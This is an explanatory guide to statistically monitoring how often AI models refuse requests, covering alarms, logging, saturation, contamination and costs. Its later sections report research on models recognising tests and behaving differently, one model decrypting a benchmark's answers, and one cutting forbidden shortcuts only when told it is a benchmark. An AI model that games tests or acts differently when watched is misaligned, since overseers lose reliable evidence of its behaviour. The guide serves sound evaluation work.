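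However, the textbook formula usually gives limits that are too wide for a fixed suite. It assumes that every wave draws new requests, and results usually vary less when the same requests are repeated. For DeepSeek's complete English waves, the formula gives limits of about 67 and 125 refusals. The actual counts stayed between 94 and 98, so DeepSeek could have started refusing 20 more records without triggering an alarm. Limits based on the observed variation would be about 91 and 100, but five waves are too few to set them reliably.

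Small categories need a simpler rule, because the normal distribution fits them poorly. Suppose a suite has 52 categories of ten requests that a model normally answers, and the model refuses 1% of the requests by chance in any wave. If the model's behavior didn't change, an alarm set at two refusals in a category would still go off about six times a year, while an alarm set at three would go off about once every six or seven years. GPT-5's two abortion articles would trigger the first alarm but not the second.

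Three-standard-deviation limits are also slow to catch small, lasting changes. An exponentially weighted moving average combines each new rate $x_t$ with the earlier ones:

$$E_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)E_{t-1}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the average varies a third as much as the results of single waves, so its limits can be a third as wide. After a lasting shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the average would typically cross its limits in five or six waves, compared with about 15 for an ordinary chart.

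### From an alarm to a finding

Even on a good chart, an alarm shows only where a change may have occurred. Before reporting a change, the tester should rerun the requests and compare the results with repeated runs from before the alarm. The best time to collect this baseline, which AI Watchman lacked, is at the start of monitoring. Metaxa and Engler recommend sending each prompt 15 to 25 times.

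This would be expensive for AI Watchman, which uses about 19 million input tokens (pieces of words) and a similar number of output tokens in each wave. Refusal suites usually have much shorter prompts. If a request and its response total 600 tokens, running 400 requests 25 times takes 6 million tokens, about a sixth of one AI Watchman wave.

After the baseline, one run per request is enough for routine screening. When a category triggers an alarm, the tester should rerun every request in it 25 times within a day or so. Rerunning only the requests that changed would make the results prone to regression to the mean and miss cases like "Anti-abortion movements". The tester should also rerun an equal number of requests from categories that raised no alarm. If their results have changed too, the cause is probably a broader change in the service or a fault in the test.

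Suppose the fraud category has ten requests, and a model refused them in 230 of 250 baseline runs. In a later wave it refuses only six of the ten, which triggers an alarm. If 250 reruns produce about 230 refusals again, the alarm was noise. If they produce 150, the tester should compare refusal rates request by request, counting each request once. A lower rate on eight requests and no change on the other two would give a $p$ of 0.008.

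The last check is whether the change still appears in the next scheduled wave of tests. If an unchanged service produces four false alarms a year and each has a 5% chance of passing the later checks, a false finding will occur about once every five years. A real change may disappear before the next wave, as may have happened with GPT-5's stricter handling of abortion. The tester can still report such a change if the reruns clearly differed from the baseline, but should describe it as temporary.

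A change in the judge can also trigger an alarm. Li checks for this by having the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labelled examples. The monitored service can't affect these examples, so if their scores change, the judge must have changed.

To avoid false alarms from constant checking, Li uses a method that works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and, with each new score, bets that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the tester checks. In tests on scoring the quality of AI responses, the method detected a switch to a different judge model in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the monitored system. When the judge received stricter instructions instead, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

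### Websites, developer interfaces and countries

AI Watchman queries models through their APIs. To estimate what ChatGPT users would see, Dai and colleagues combined a GPT model's responses with results from OpenAI's moderation endpoint. The ChatGPT website may behave differently.

For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to ChatGPT and Gemini in October 2025, once through each service's website and once through its developer interface. Judges then decided which response in each pair was more restricted, whether through an outright refusal or warnings and evasions.

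| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: interface stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: interface stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

GPT-4o rated the website stricter in 18% of pairs for both Gemini and ChatGPT, and the developer interface stricter in 9% of pairs for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes these figures as the share of responses that each route moderated.

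Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive than the developer interfaces. All three judges lean that way, but the evidence is weaker than their agreement suggests. The human and GPT-4o results could both be due to chance (for GPT-4o, $p$ is about 0.12 for Gemini and 0.5 for ChatGPT). Claude's results are much more one-sided, but on ChatGPT's responses it agreed with the human verdicts only 14% of the time. A separate classifier found the opposite for Gemini, labelling 89% of the developer-interface responses as moderated, compared with 78% of those from the website.

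The study also had no harmless requests for comparison, and it didn't repeat any prompts, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs. But it does show that the website and the developer interface aren't interchangeable. ChatGPT's responses were about twice as long on the website, while Gemini's were longer through the developer interface.

A tester should keep a separate series of results for each way of accessing a model, such as a website or a developer interface. Websites are harder to monitor because they may block automated requests. This happened in one study, and the researchers had to enter the prompts by hand. One compromise is to run the full suite through the developer interface and enter a small fixed sample by hand on the website.

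The user's country may also affect refusals. For *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (NDSS security symposium, February 2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected over 700,000 responses from 15 models in 13 languages. They queried the online models through virtual private networks, which made the requests appear to come from 12 different countries. They counted both refusals and softer restrictions, such as evasive answers.

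Russia had the highest overall rate, at 33.0% compared with an average of 29.8%. But the GPT and Gemini models were unavailable from Russia, which left DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude had the highest rate of all the models and GPT-4.1 the lowest, so the mix of available models could explain Russia's result even if location had no effect.

Comparing one model across countries avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash restricted its responses to a set of statements about German politics over 50% of the time when queried from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. This was one of the most extreme of many cases, and the researchers sent each query only once, so the result needs repeating. Still, a tester who moved a monitoring server from Brazil to India might record a change that no user in either country had experienced.

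German prompts got the most outright refusals (13.3%), while Zulu prompts got the most soft restrictions (24.9%) and the highest combined rate. A monitor that counted only outright refusals would miss many of the restrictions on Zulu prompts.

### What to record in each wave

Even a dated version of a model can behave differently a year later. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured bias for or against certain founders by having AI models decide how much to invest in invented startups. Facchini gave the same dated version of GPT-4.1 identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026. The average advantage for founders from elite universities fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and the nine measured effects together changed by more than chance would explain ($p$ = 0.005). Five weeks later, the university effect was almost unchanged, which makes ordinary variation between runs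 a less likely explanation for the earlier fall.

Facchini couldn't determine what had changed behind the model's name. The first wave's records also leave out which model the provider reported using, so the main evidence of which model was tested is the code that sent the requests. That code may not identify the model that answered, because providers sometimes redirect requests. From 8 October 2026, for example, Google answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

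The details are cheap to save during a wave and often impossible to recover later:

| Record | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Exact text and version of every request | An edited or corrupted prompt |
| Model requested, model that answered, and any system fingerprint the provider returns | A redirect or silent update |
| Access path, account type, country and language | A change in who the service thinks is asking |
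| System prompt, temperature, reasoning settings and tools | A change in the test settings |
| Time of each request and response | A change partway through a wave |
| Full response, error codes and filter notices | A new style of refusal or a new filter |
| Requests planned, sent, retried and missing | An incomplete wave |
| Judge's version, instructions and scores on fixed examples | A change in scoring |

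Recording the time of each response is particularly useful when a wave takes many days. If a service changes on the fifth day of a ten-day wave, the overall refusal rate mixes old and new behaviour. Sending the requests in random order also helps, because otherwise the change would seem to affect only the categories sent last.

Metaxa and Engler point out that many chatbots now store information about users and draw on earlier conversations. In a consumer app, a test account that asks about fraud every week may therefore start to get different responses. The tester should switch memory off if possible, start every request in a new conversation, and occasionally compare the results with those from a new account.

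The log should also include changes to the method. On 15 August 2025, AI Watchman began shortening and resubmitting articles that a model had refused as too long. This would lower the refusal rate even if the model stayed the same, so rates from before and after that date aren't directly comparable.

### The case for permanent monitoring

In an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Metaxa and Engler argue that society needs permanent monitoring of what AI models say about politics. The views are their own, since Carnegie takes no institutional position. Metaxa helped create AI Watchman.

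Metaxa and Engler base part of their argument on chatbots' possible political influence. In a March 2026 poll, 46% of Americans said they got news from AI at least occasionally, and experiments have found that AI-written political messages are persuasive. Researchers could use the saved responses to study whether chatbots affected an election. Metaxa and Engler don't expect companies to supply such records, because social media companies have been unreliable about giving researchers data. They compare monitoring to the long-running surveys that economists and education researchers use, which public agencies often fund.

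The main obstacle to regular monitoring is cost. Dai and colleagues paid about $10 per wave for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. They estimate that weekly waves would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in API fees, excluding staff time. Repeating every prompt 15 to 25 times would raise the annual cost to between $170,000 and $360,000, and 100 repeats would cost over $1 million.

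Repeating only the items that trigger an alarm is far cheaper. Sending GPT-5 ten flagged and ten unflagged articles, 25 times each, would cost roughly $20 to $35 at those prices. Staff time may be the larger expense. When the team moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, it needed an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases and had to read hundreds of responses to find subtler refusals.

Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and foundations and universities to build shared monitoring systems. They also call for a federal research programme and legal protection for auditors whom companies might sue. Sharing would save several teams from paying for nearly identical rounds of testing, but an error in a shared suite or judge would affect everyone's results. Publishing the full responses would let other researchers check for such errors.

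Facchini argues that formal audits should follow changes to a model instead of a fixed calendar, and that providers should have to announce those changes. Providers currently promise anywhere from no notice to six months, and they can edit the documents containing these promises at any time. Until announcements are reliable, scheduled waves of testing are still needed to detect the changes that should prompt a fuller audit.

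## Ageing, gaming and models that recognise tests

A tester can run the same suite on schedule for years, with careful logs and a fixed judge, and still get scores that are a poor measure of how a service treats ordinary users. Models may come to refuse nearly every request in the suite. Developers may train on it, deliberately or not. A model may recognise the requests as a test and respond differently. Whoever publishes the results may leave out the unflattering ones.

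### Saturation

Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes statistical analyses of AI tests, marks SORRY-Bench as saturated, meaning that nearly all models score near the top and the test can no longer tell them apart. The lab analysed 7,200 responses from 31 models, using human labels made when Xie and colleagues built the suite. The responses cover 450 requests, ten more than the final version has, so they probably come from an earlier release.

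The analysis uses a Rasch model, a formula that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed for school tests. It places models and requests on a single scale and calculates the chance of a refusal from the distance between them:

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - z + c)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's strictness, $z$ is the request's difficulty (how strict a model has to be to refuse it half the time), and $c$ is an offset, which is zero in the examples below. A model has an 88% chance of refusing a request when its strictness is two units above the request's difficulty, and a 98% chance when it is four units above.

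The lab fitted the formula to 80% of the responses and tested it on the other 20%. When a refusal and a non-refusal from that 20% were compared, the formula gave the actual refusal a higher probability of refusal about 88% of the time, so it predicts individual responses fairly well.

Eight of the 31 models got the same label on every request. The formula has no finite strictness value for such a model, because a more extreme value always fits slightly better, so the lab could only place these eight at the edge of the scale. Some may be there partly by chance, since people labelled only a small fraction of the possible combinations of model, request and wording. The other 23 differed from one another. On these data alone, "saturated" seems a little strong for models from 2024 or earlier, although newer models may well cluster closer to the top.

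A response gives the most information about a model's strictness when the model is equally likely to refuse or comply. In a Rasch model, the information from one response is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a refusal. This is 0.25 at a 50% refusal rate and about 0.01 at 99%. A set of 440 requests that a model refuses 99% of the time therefore measures its strictness about as precisely as 17 requests that it refuses half the time.

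Suppose a model's strictness falls from 6 to 5 between two waves. These are the expected results on easy and hard requests:

| Requests | Difficulty | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 easy ones | 0 | 439 | 437 |
| 440 hard ones | 5 | 322 | 220 |

A saturated suite, whose requests are easy for the model to refuse, can still reveal a serious failure, such as a filter that stopped working. It can't record an improvement or measure gradual weakening, since a slightly weaker model would still refuse almost all of the easy requests.

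The tester can find requests that no longer help compare models by estimating each request's difficulty and looking for those several units below the strictness of every current model. Requests that strict models answer and lax models refuse also need checking, because the wording may be ambiguous or the labels wrong. Both checks need a lot of data. SORRY-Bench has an average of 16 human labels per request, and even if all 16 are refusals, the Wilson interval for the refusal rate extends down to 81%.

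The tester can put old and new requests on the same scale by running some models on both. If a model with a strictness of 2 refuses 88% of the old requests (difficulty 0) and 73% of the new ones, the new ones have a difficulty of about 1. A later model that refuses 82% of the new requests then has a strictness of about 2.5, and would probably have refused 92% of the old ones. Converting odds across a bridge between two suites works the same way, because halving every model's odds of refusing is the same as making the requests 0.69 units harder.

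All this assumes that a single number can describe how strict a model is. The assumption fails if a developer retrains only a fraud classifier, because fraud requests then become easier to refuse for that service alone. As with a bridge, the tester should use several models and check whether any category has shifted relative to the others.

### Contamination and trigger words

A developer can cheat on a refusal suite by training on the requests alone, because every harmful request has the same expected response. The questions in a knowledge test, by contrast, are of limited use for cheating without the answers. Training on a refusal suite needn't be a deliberate attempt to cheat, since safety training requires harmful requests and public datasets are an obvious place to get them.

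Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how badly a public test can leak, although the test doesn't measure refusals. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure information online. Its answers had spread through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions, where a model could come across them during the test. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

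The evidence about refusal tests is less direct. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examines the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, and finds an unusual number of words and phrases that make the harm obvious. Some name the crime outright, and others ask for a tutorial. The paper argues that even fairly unskilled criminals rarely write this way.

The phrase counts from the two datasets show that a model could refuse most of these requests by reacting to a few words. It would then refuse fewer of the same requests if they were written in plainer language. The counts can't establish how criminals write to chatbots, because that would require comparing the datasets with harmful requests from real users.

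A tester can check for contamination and for reliance on trigger words by writing new requests that match the public ones in category and severity. Suppose a tester has 200 public requests and writes 200 new ones. Two reviewers rate the severity of all 400 without knowing which are new, and the tester revises the new set until the ratings match. The new requests may still be harder in some way the reviewers missed. The tester therefore includes an older model whose developer released it before the public set appeared:

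| Model | Public requests refused | New requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 160 of 200 (80%) | 156 of 200 (78%) |
| Current model | 194 of 200 (97%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |

The older model can't have trained on the public set, and it refused the new requests only slightly less often than the public ones. With the same change in odds, the current model would have refused about 193 of the new requests, but it refused 170. A difference this large between the two models' changes is unlikely to arise by chance ($p$ is about 0.002). The public score therefore overstates the current model's refusal rate on requests of this kind by more than ten percentage points.

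The gap could mean that the developer trained on the public set, but a filter that reacts to familiar phrases would produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two, the tester could write half of the new requests with the usual trigger words and half without. If refusals drop only on the half without them, the wording is the more likely explanation. If refusals drop equally on both halves, the model may have learned the particular requests, which can also happen when a developer fixes only the prompts that made the news.

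Similar results on the old and new requests are more reassuring than a gap, though only if the new requests aren't close imitations of the old ones. Developers ought to train models in ways that improve refusals on both sets. MLCommons could use AILuminate's public and private prompts to make this comparison for every system it grades, provided the two sets are equally hard.

### Noticing a test

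Researchers have looked for signs that language models, like people, sometimes behave better when they recognise that they are being studied. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probes could distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. They also classified current safety tests as tests, which suggests that the model represents them as artificial.

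*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model recognised a test and this affected its behaviour in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The 43% is the share scoring at least 6, which required a link between the model's recognition of the test and a concrete choice it made.

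Anthropic's measure doesn't show how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, which is what a tester most needs to know. As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of the size of that change, or even its direction.

In some models, counting explicit mentions of a test would miss most cases where the model recognises one. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%, so a tester who counted only mentions would have concluded that recognition was declining. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more broadly that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving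 AI systems are weakening. Such monitors typically read a model's written reasoning, which is also where a tester would look for mentions of a test.

Anthropic's figures come from audits, which tend to be longer and more elaborate than a single harmful request. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) used benchmarks of harmful requests and tasks, including SORRY-Bench. The open models in the study mentioned a test in their reasoning for 12.6% to 51.8% of responses, depending on the model and benchmark.

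### Does noticing a test increase refusals?

A model that recognises a test may refuse more because the tester seems to want caution. Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that it may instead comply more readily because nothing real seems to be at stake.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found that Qwen3-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning, refused more often when that reasoning mentioned a test, especially a test of its safety. They chose 55 harmful requests that had prompted the most talk of tests, generated 500 responses to each, and sorted the responses by what the reasoning said about a test:

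| What the reasoning mentioned | Responses | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of the model's abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of unspecified purpose | 1,103 | 77.2% |

Part of the gap between 34.7% and 79.8% comes from the requests themselves, because a blatant request is more likely both to look like a safety test and to be refused. Giving each request equal weight narrows the gap from 45 points to 35. The effect on the total score is smaller than the gap because most responses didn't mention a test. The overall refusal rate was about ten points above the rate for those responses, even though the researchers had picked requests that provoked mentions of testing.

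To test for cause and effect, Zhuang and Aranguri took reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test, replaced one sentence with a remark about being tested, and let the model continue, using 52 requests with 50 continuations each. The refusal rate was 21.9 points higher after a remark that the user was testing the model's ability to refuse than after a remark about testing its ability to follow complex instructions. One passage in the paper's results gives the opposite direction, but the discussion and the charts of refusal rates support the direction reported here.

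The experiment compares the model's behaviour under two beliefs about a test. As the researchers acknowledge, it can't show how behaviour under either belief would differ from behaviour in ordinary use. Besides announcing a test, the inserted remarks mention the ability to refuse, which may remind the model that refusing is an option.

Feng and colleagues tried to separate the two effects inside QwQ-32B, a related open model. They looked for neurons (small units of the network) whose activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning. They then fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average level for the other sentences. Mentions of a test fell to at most 1.4% in all their main experiments, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

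Refusals fell too, even in responses that didn't mention a test. Feng and colleagues estimate that the model's written remarks about being tested explain only 4% to 10% of the fall. About half of it occurred because the same neurons also push the model directly towards refusing. When the researchers preserved that push, they recovered about half of the lost refusals, and mentions of a test stayed rare.

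This weakens earlier evidence from experiments in which researchers raised or lowered test recognition and refusals changed with it, since the researchers may have been adjusting both at once. Models may still behave differently in tests. The part of the fall that neither route explains could reflect recognition that the model never stated. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams showed that this can happen. They trained coding models to use a certain programming style more often in tests. After they removed every detectable mention of a test from one model's reasoning, a seven-point difference in style remained. In a smaller model, the difference was 65 points.

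Remarks about a test in a model's reasoning don't always have much effect on its behaviour. A draft report by Jonnalagadda (2026) describes earlier experiments on open models in which adding or removing such remarks partway through the reasoning made little difference. One possible explanation is that the prompt had already determined the response.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' safety decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective raised its scores substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered them. This fits Zhuang and Aranguri's finding that a model's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than whether it notices that it is being tested.

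By contrast, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative, found that a single line about testing had a large effect on Claude Fable 5.2. In a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Cheating isn't refusal, but the comparison suggests that a check that found no effect on one version may not hold for the next.

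### How recognition can create a false trend

If recognising a test always added the same few points to the refusal rate, a tester could still measure change, because the extra points would cancel out between waves. The trouble starts when recognition itself becomes more common. Let $a$ be the share of responses in which the model recognises the test:

$$\text{measured rate} = a \times R_{\text{test}} + (1-a) \times R_{\text{ordinary}}$$

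Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 90% otherwise. If the share of test prompts it recognises rises from 20% to 80%, the measured refusal rate rises from 91.6% to 96.4%, even though ordinary users would see no change.

Ordinary development can cause such a rise. Feng and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from three stages of its training. On SORRY-Bench and a similar test, the model mentioned a test about equally often after the first two stages, but much more often after the third, in which it practised on problems whose answers a program could check. Bharadwaj summarises a study by AISI and the research company Goodfire, which found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

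Testers can check whether a model is sensitive to tests by sending a random sample of requests in three versions: unchanged, with a line announcing a safety test, and with an unrelated line of similar length. If the announcement raises refusals from 90% to 97% and the unrelated line has no effect, the model is sensitive to tests. If neither line has any effect, the result is ambiguous, because the model may already have recognised the unchanged requests as a test.

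The tester can also make the requests harder to recognise as tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied open models in scenarios where an agent has a reason to misbehave, and found that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting was. If this carries over to refusals, adding a company name and a date to a crude request won't help much, and it would be better to write what a person with that aim would plausibly type, without trigger words or exam-like formatting. The study also found that removing system-prompt instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated recognition, so the tester should leave them out unless the real service uses them.

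### Comparing a suite with real conversations

Even a carefully written prompt is only a guess at what people ask. Companies can check a suite against their own traffic, but outsiders usually can't. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat, a public substitute for that traffic made up of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024.

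Sheahan and Carroll, of OpenAI, took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five recent OpenAI models write new final responses. A judge checked these responses for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, including help with violent and non-violent wrongdoing. The researchers compared the results with estimates from at least 200,000 real conversations per model.

For three of the models, predictions from the public conversations differed from the real rates by a factor of about three on average. That is impressive for data two or three years old, but too coarse for many purposes. A predicted rate of 0.1% could easily mean a real rate of 0.03% or 0.3%, and 5% of the predictions were off by more than a factor of ten. Errors were about 37 times larger for behaviour involving agents, which the old conversations hardly cover.

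Ordinary conversations also contain few harmful requests, so the method mostly measures the rate of bad responses among all responses rather than a refusal rate. For tracking, the tester could rerun one fixed sample of the public conversations in every wave to see whether bad responses or mistaken refusals were becoming more common in fairly natural use. The tester could also pick out the harmful requests and compare refusals on them with refusals on the suite. If refusals rise only on the suite, the rise may not extend to real users.

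WildChat will age too. Several research teams have already built tests from it, and developers can train on it like any other public dataset.

### Selective reporting

A developer can mislead readers by choosing which accurate scores to publish. Suppose a new model refuses as often as the old one, and its developer runs ten suites on both. By chance, the new model will score higher on about half of them. If the developer publishes only those, readers will see improvement on every suite reported. Choosing between system prompts, temperatures or repeated runs after seeing the results has the same effect.

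Stanford CRFM cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and others had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. It describes the selection in companies' reports as narrow and idiosyncratic. As a result, readers often couldn't compare one company's results with another's. This isn't evidence that anyone hid bad results, since many of the 102 benchmarks may have been outdated or poor.

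Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

Registering a plan in advance limits this freedom. Before the first wave, the tester publishes the suite's version, the models and settings, the number of runs, the judge, the main comparison and the size of change that will trigger an alarm. The tester can still explore the data afterwards but has to label those findings as exploratory. Jonnalagadda's report separates an exploratory study of eight models from a registered replication on one of them.

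If the requests are secret, a plan can't list them, but the tester can publish a hash of the file that contains them. A hash is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing one character in the file changes the code, and in practice nobody can work back from the code to the contents. When the tester releases the requests later, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the file is the one described in the plan. The tester should publish only one hash per wave, because someone who published ten could later reveal whichever file gave the best result. A hash doesn't show whether the requests were any good.

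### Private items and outside testers

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps the test items behind its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of training data. The company writes its own benchmarks, runs new releases on them and says it publishes every result. In early December 2026 the tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 reports, one for each model.

Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models, and the main score is the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. These tests use deliberate attacks, so they don't measure how often either model refuses plainly worded requests. Astra's report has 16 results and Neon's has eight, so a fair comparison can use only the tests they share.

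Gray Swan gets new attacks from public competitions, which helps keep test suites from ageing. In one competition that ran from 16 to 27 November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Competition results are poorly suited to tracking change over time because the participants and their methods change, but researchers can use the attacks to build a more controlled test.

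Private requests are no longer completely private once a tester sends them to a commercial service, because the developer receives them. A contract can forbid the developer to store or train on them, but outsiders will find it hard to verify compliance. The tester can limit the damage by rotating requests. With 400 private requests, for example, the tester could replace 100 every quarter and publish the retired ones. Each request would stay in use for a year, and the overlap would keep consecutive waves comparable. Rotation can be combined with a fixed core of requests and fresh rewordings of them, which test whether a model is familiar with particular phrasings.

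Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding errors in the data. Ford and colleagues published their counts, so readers could see that GPT-5 looked more harmful than GPT-4o by one threshold and less harmful by another. If they had published only their conclusion, nobody could have checked it. Stanford CRFM similarly criticised the UK institute for publishing test results for five models in 2024 without naming them.

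*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluation reports give readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. The owner of a private suite can largely do this by publishing the rules for writing requests, a few examples from each category, the judge's error rates and the full counts. An independent auditor can inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

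The auditor's independence then matters. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, and that there are many questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science. Developers also help set expectations for this work, as when OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design outside tests. Such advice may be sound, but a tester who depends on a company for access has a reason not to offend it. Publishing the main terms of the tester's contract, especially any right the company has to delay or block results, would let readers judge how serious the problem is.

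For a long-running series, there is a stronger case for private items than for complete openness, provided the tester publishes each item after retiring it. A public suite is worth running alongside the private one because anyone can repeat it, and because a growing gap between the two scores is an early sign of contamination.

### Reading refusal from a model's internal activity

RAS, the quick check that Huang and colleagues developed, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't use responses. It starts with a reference model that refuses harmful requests fairly reliably. The researchers give it 11 safe and 11 harmful prompts and record its internal activity at the end of each prompt, before it begins to respond. For each layer $l$ of the network, they subtract the average activity for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones:

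$$r_l = \mu_l^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_l^{\text{safe}}$$

The researchers identify a "refusal direction", a pattern of model activity that distinguishes harmful prompts from safe ones. They then measure how closely a related model's activity follows this pattern on harmful prompts and on 11 prompts designed to get round safeguards. They convert this measurement to a score from 0 to 100, using other models with known compliance rates.

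Scoring five related models with this method took between a third and an eightieth of the time needed to generate and judge their responses. These figures exclude the time spent choosing layers by hand and measuring compliance in the models used for calibration, so the method saves the most time for someone who tests many versions of the same model.

RAS is better at finding broad differences than at ranking similar models. It put 127 of 153 model pairs (83%) in the same order as the behavioural test, but the exceptions can be large. One altered version of Gemma aligned less with the refusal direction on harmful prompts than the official version did, yet it complied with 7.6% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for the official version.

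A high score also doesn't mean a model is safe, because the scale is relative to the reference. The conversion formula gives every reference model about 98, however it behaves. The official version of Gemma gets that score despite complying with nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. Adding another family of models to the calibration can change existing scores, so a tester has to keep the calibration fixed to compare waves.

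Test recognition could affect RAS even though RAS is measured before the model writes anything. A model can recognise a test from the prompt alone, and Feng and colleagues found that some neurons are involved in both recognising tests and refusing. A model that became better at recognising tests might therefore get a higher RAS without becoming any stricter in ordinary use.

Huang and colleagues recommend the method for screening related models to decide which need fuller testing. A developer with 50 altered copies of an open model could use it to find the few whose refusals have probably weakened. Outside testers can't use it on commercial services, and it would miss any change in the filters around a model.
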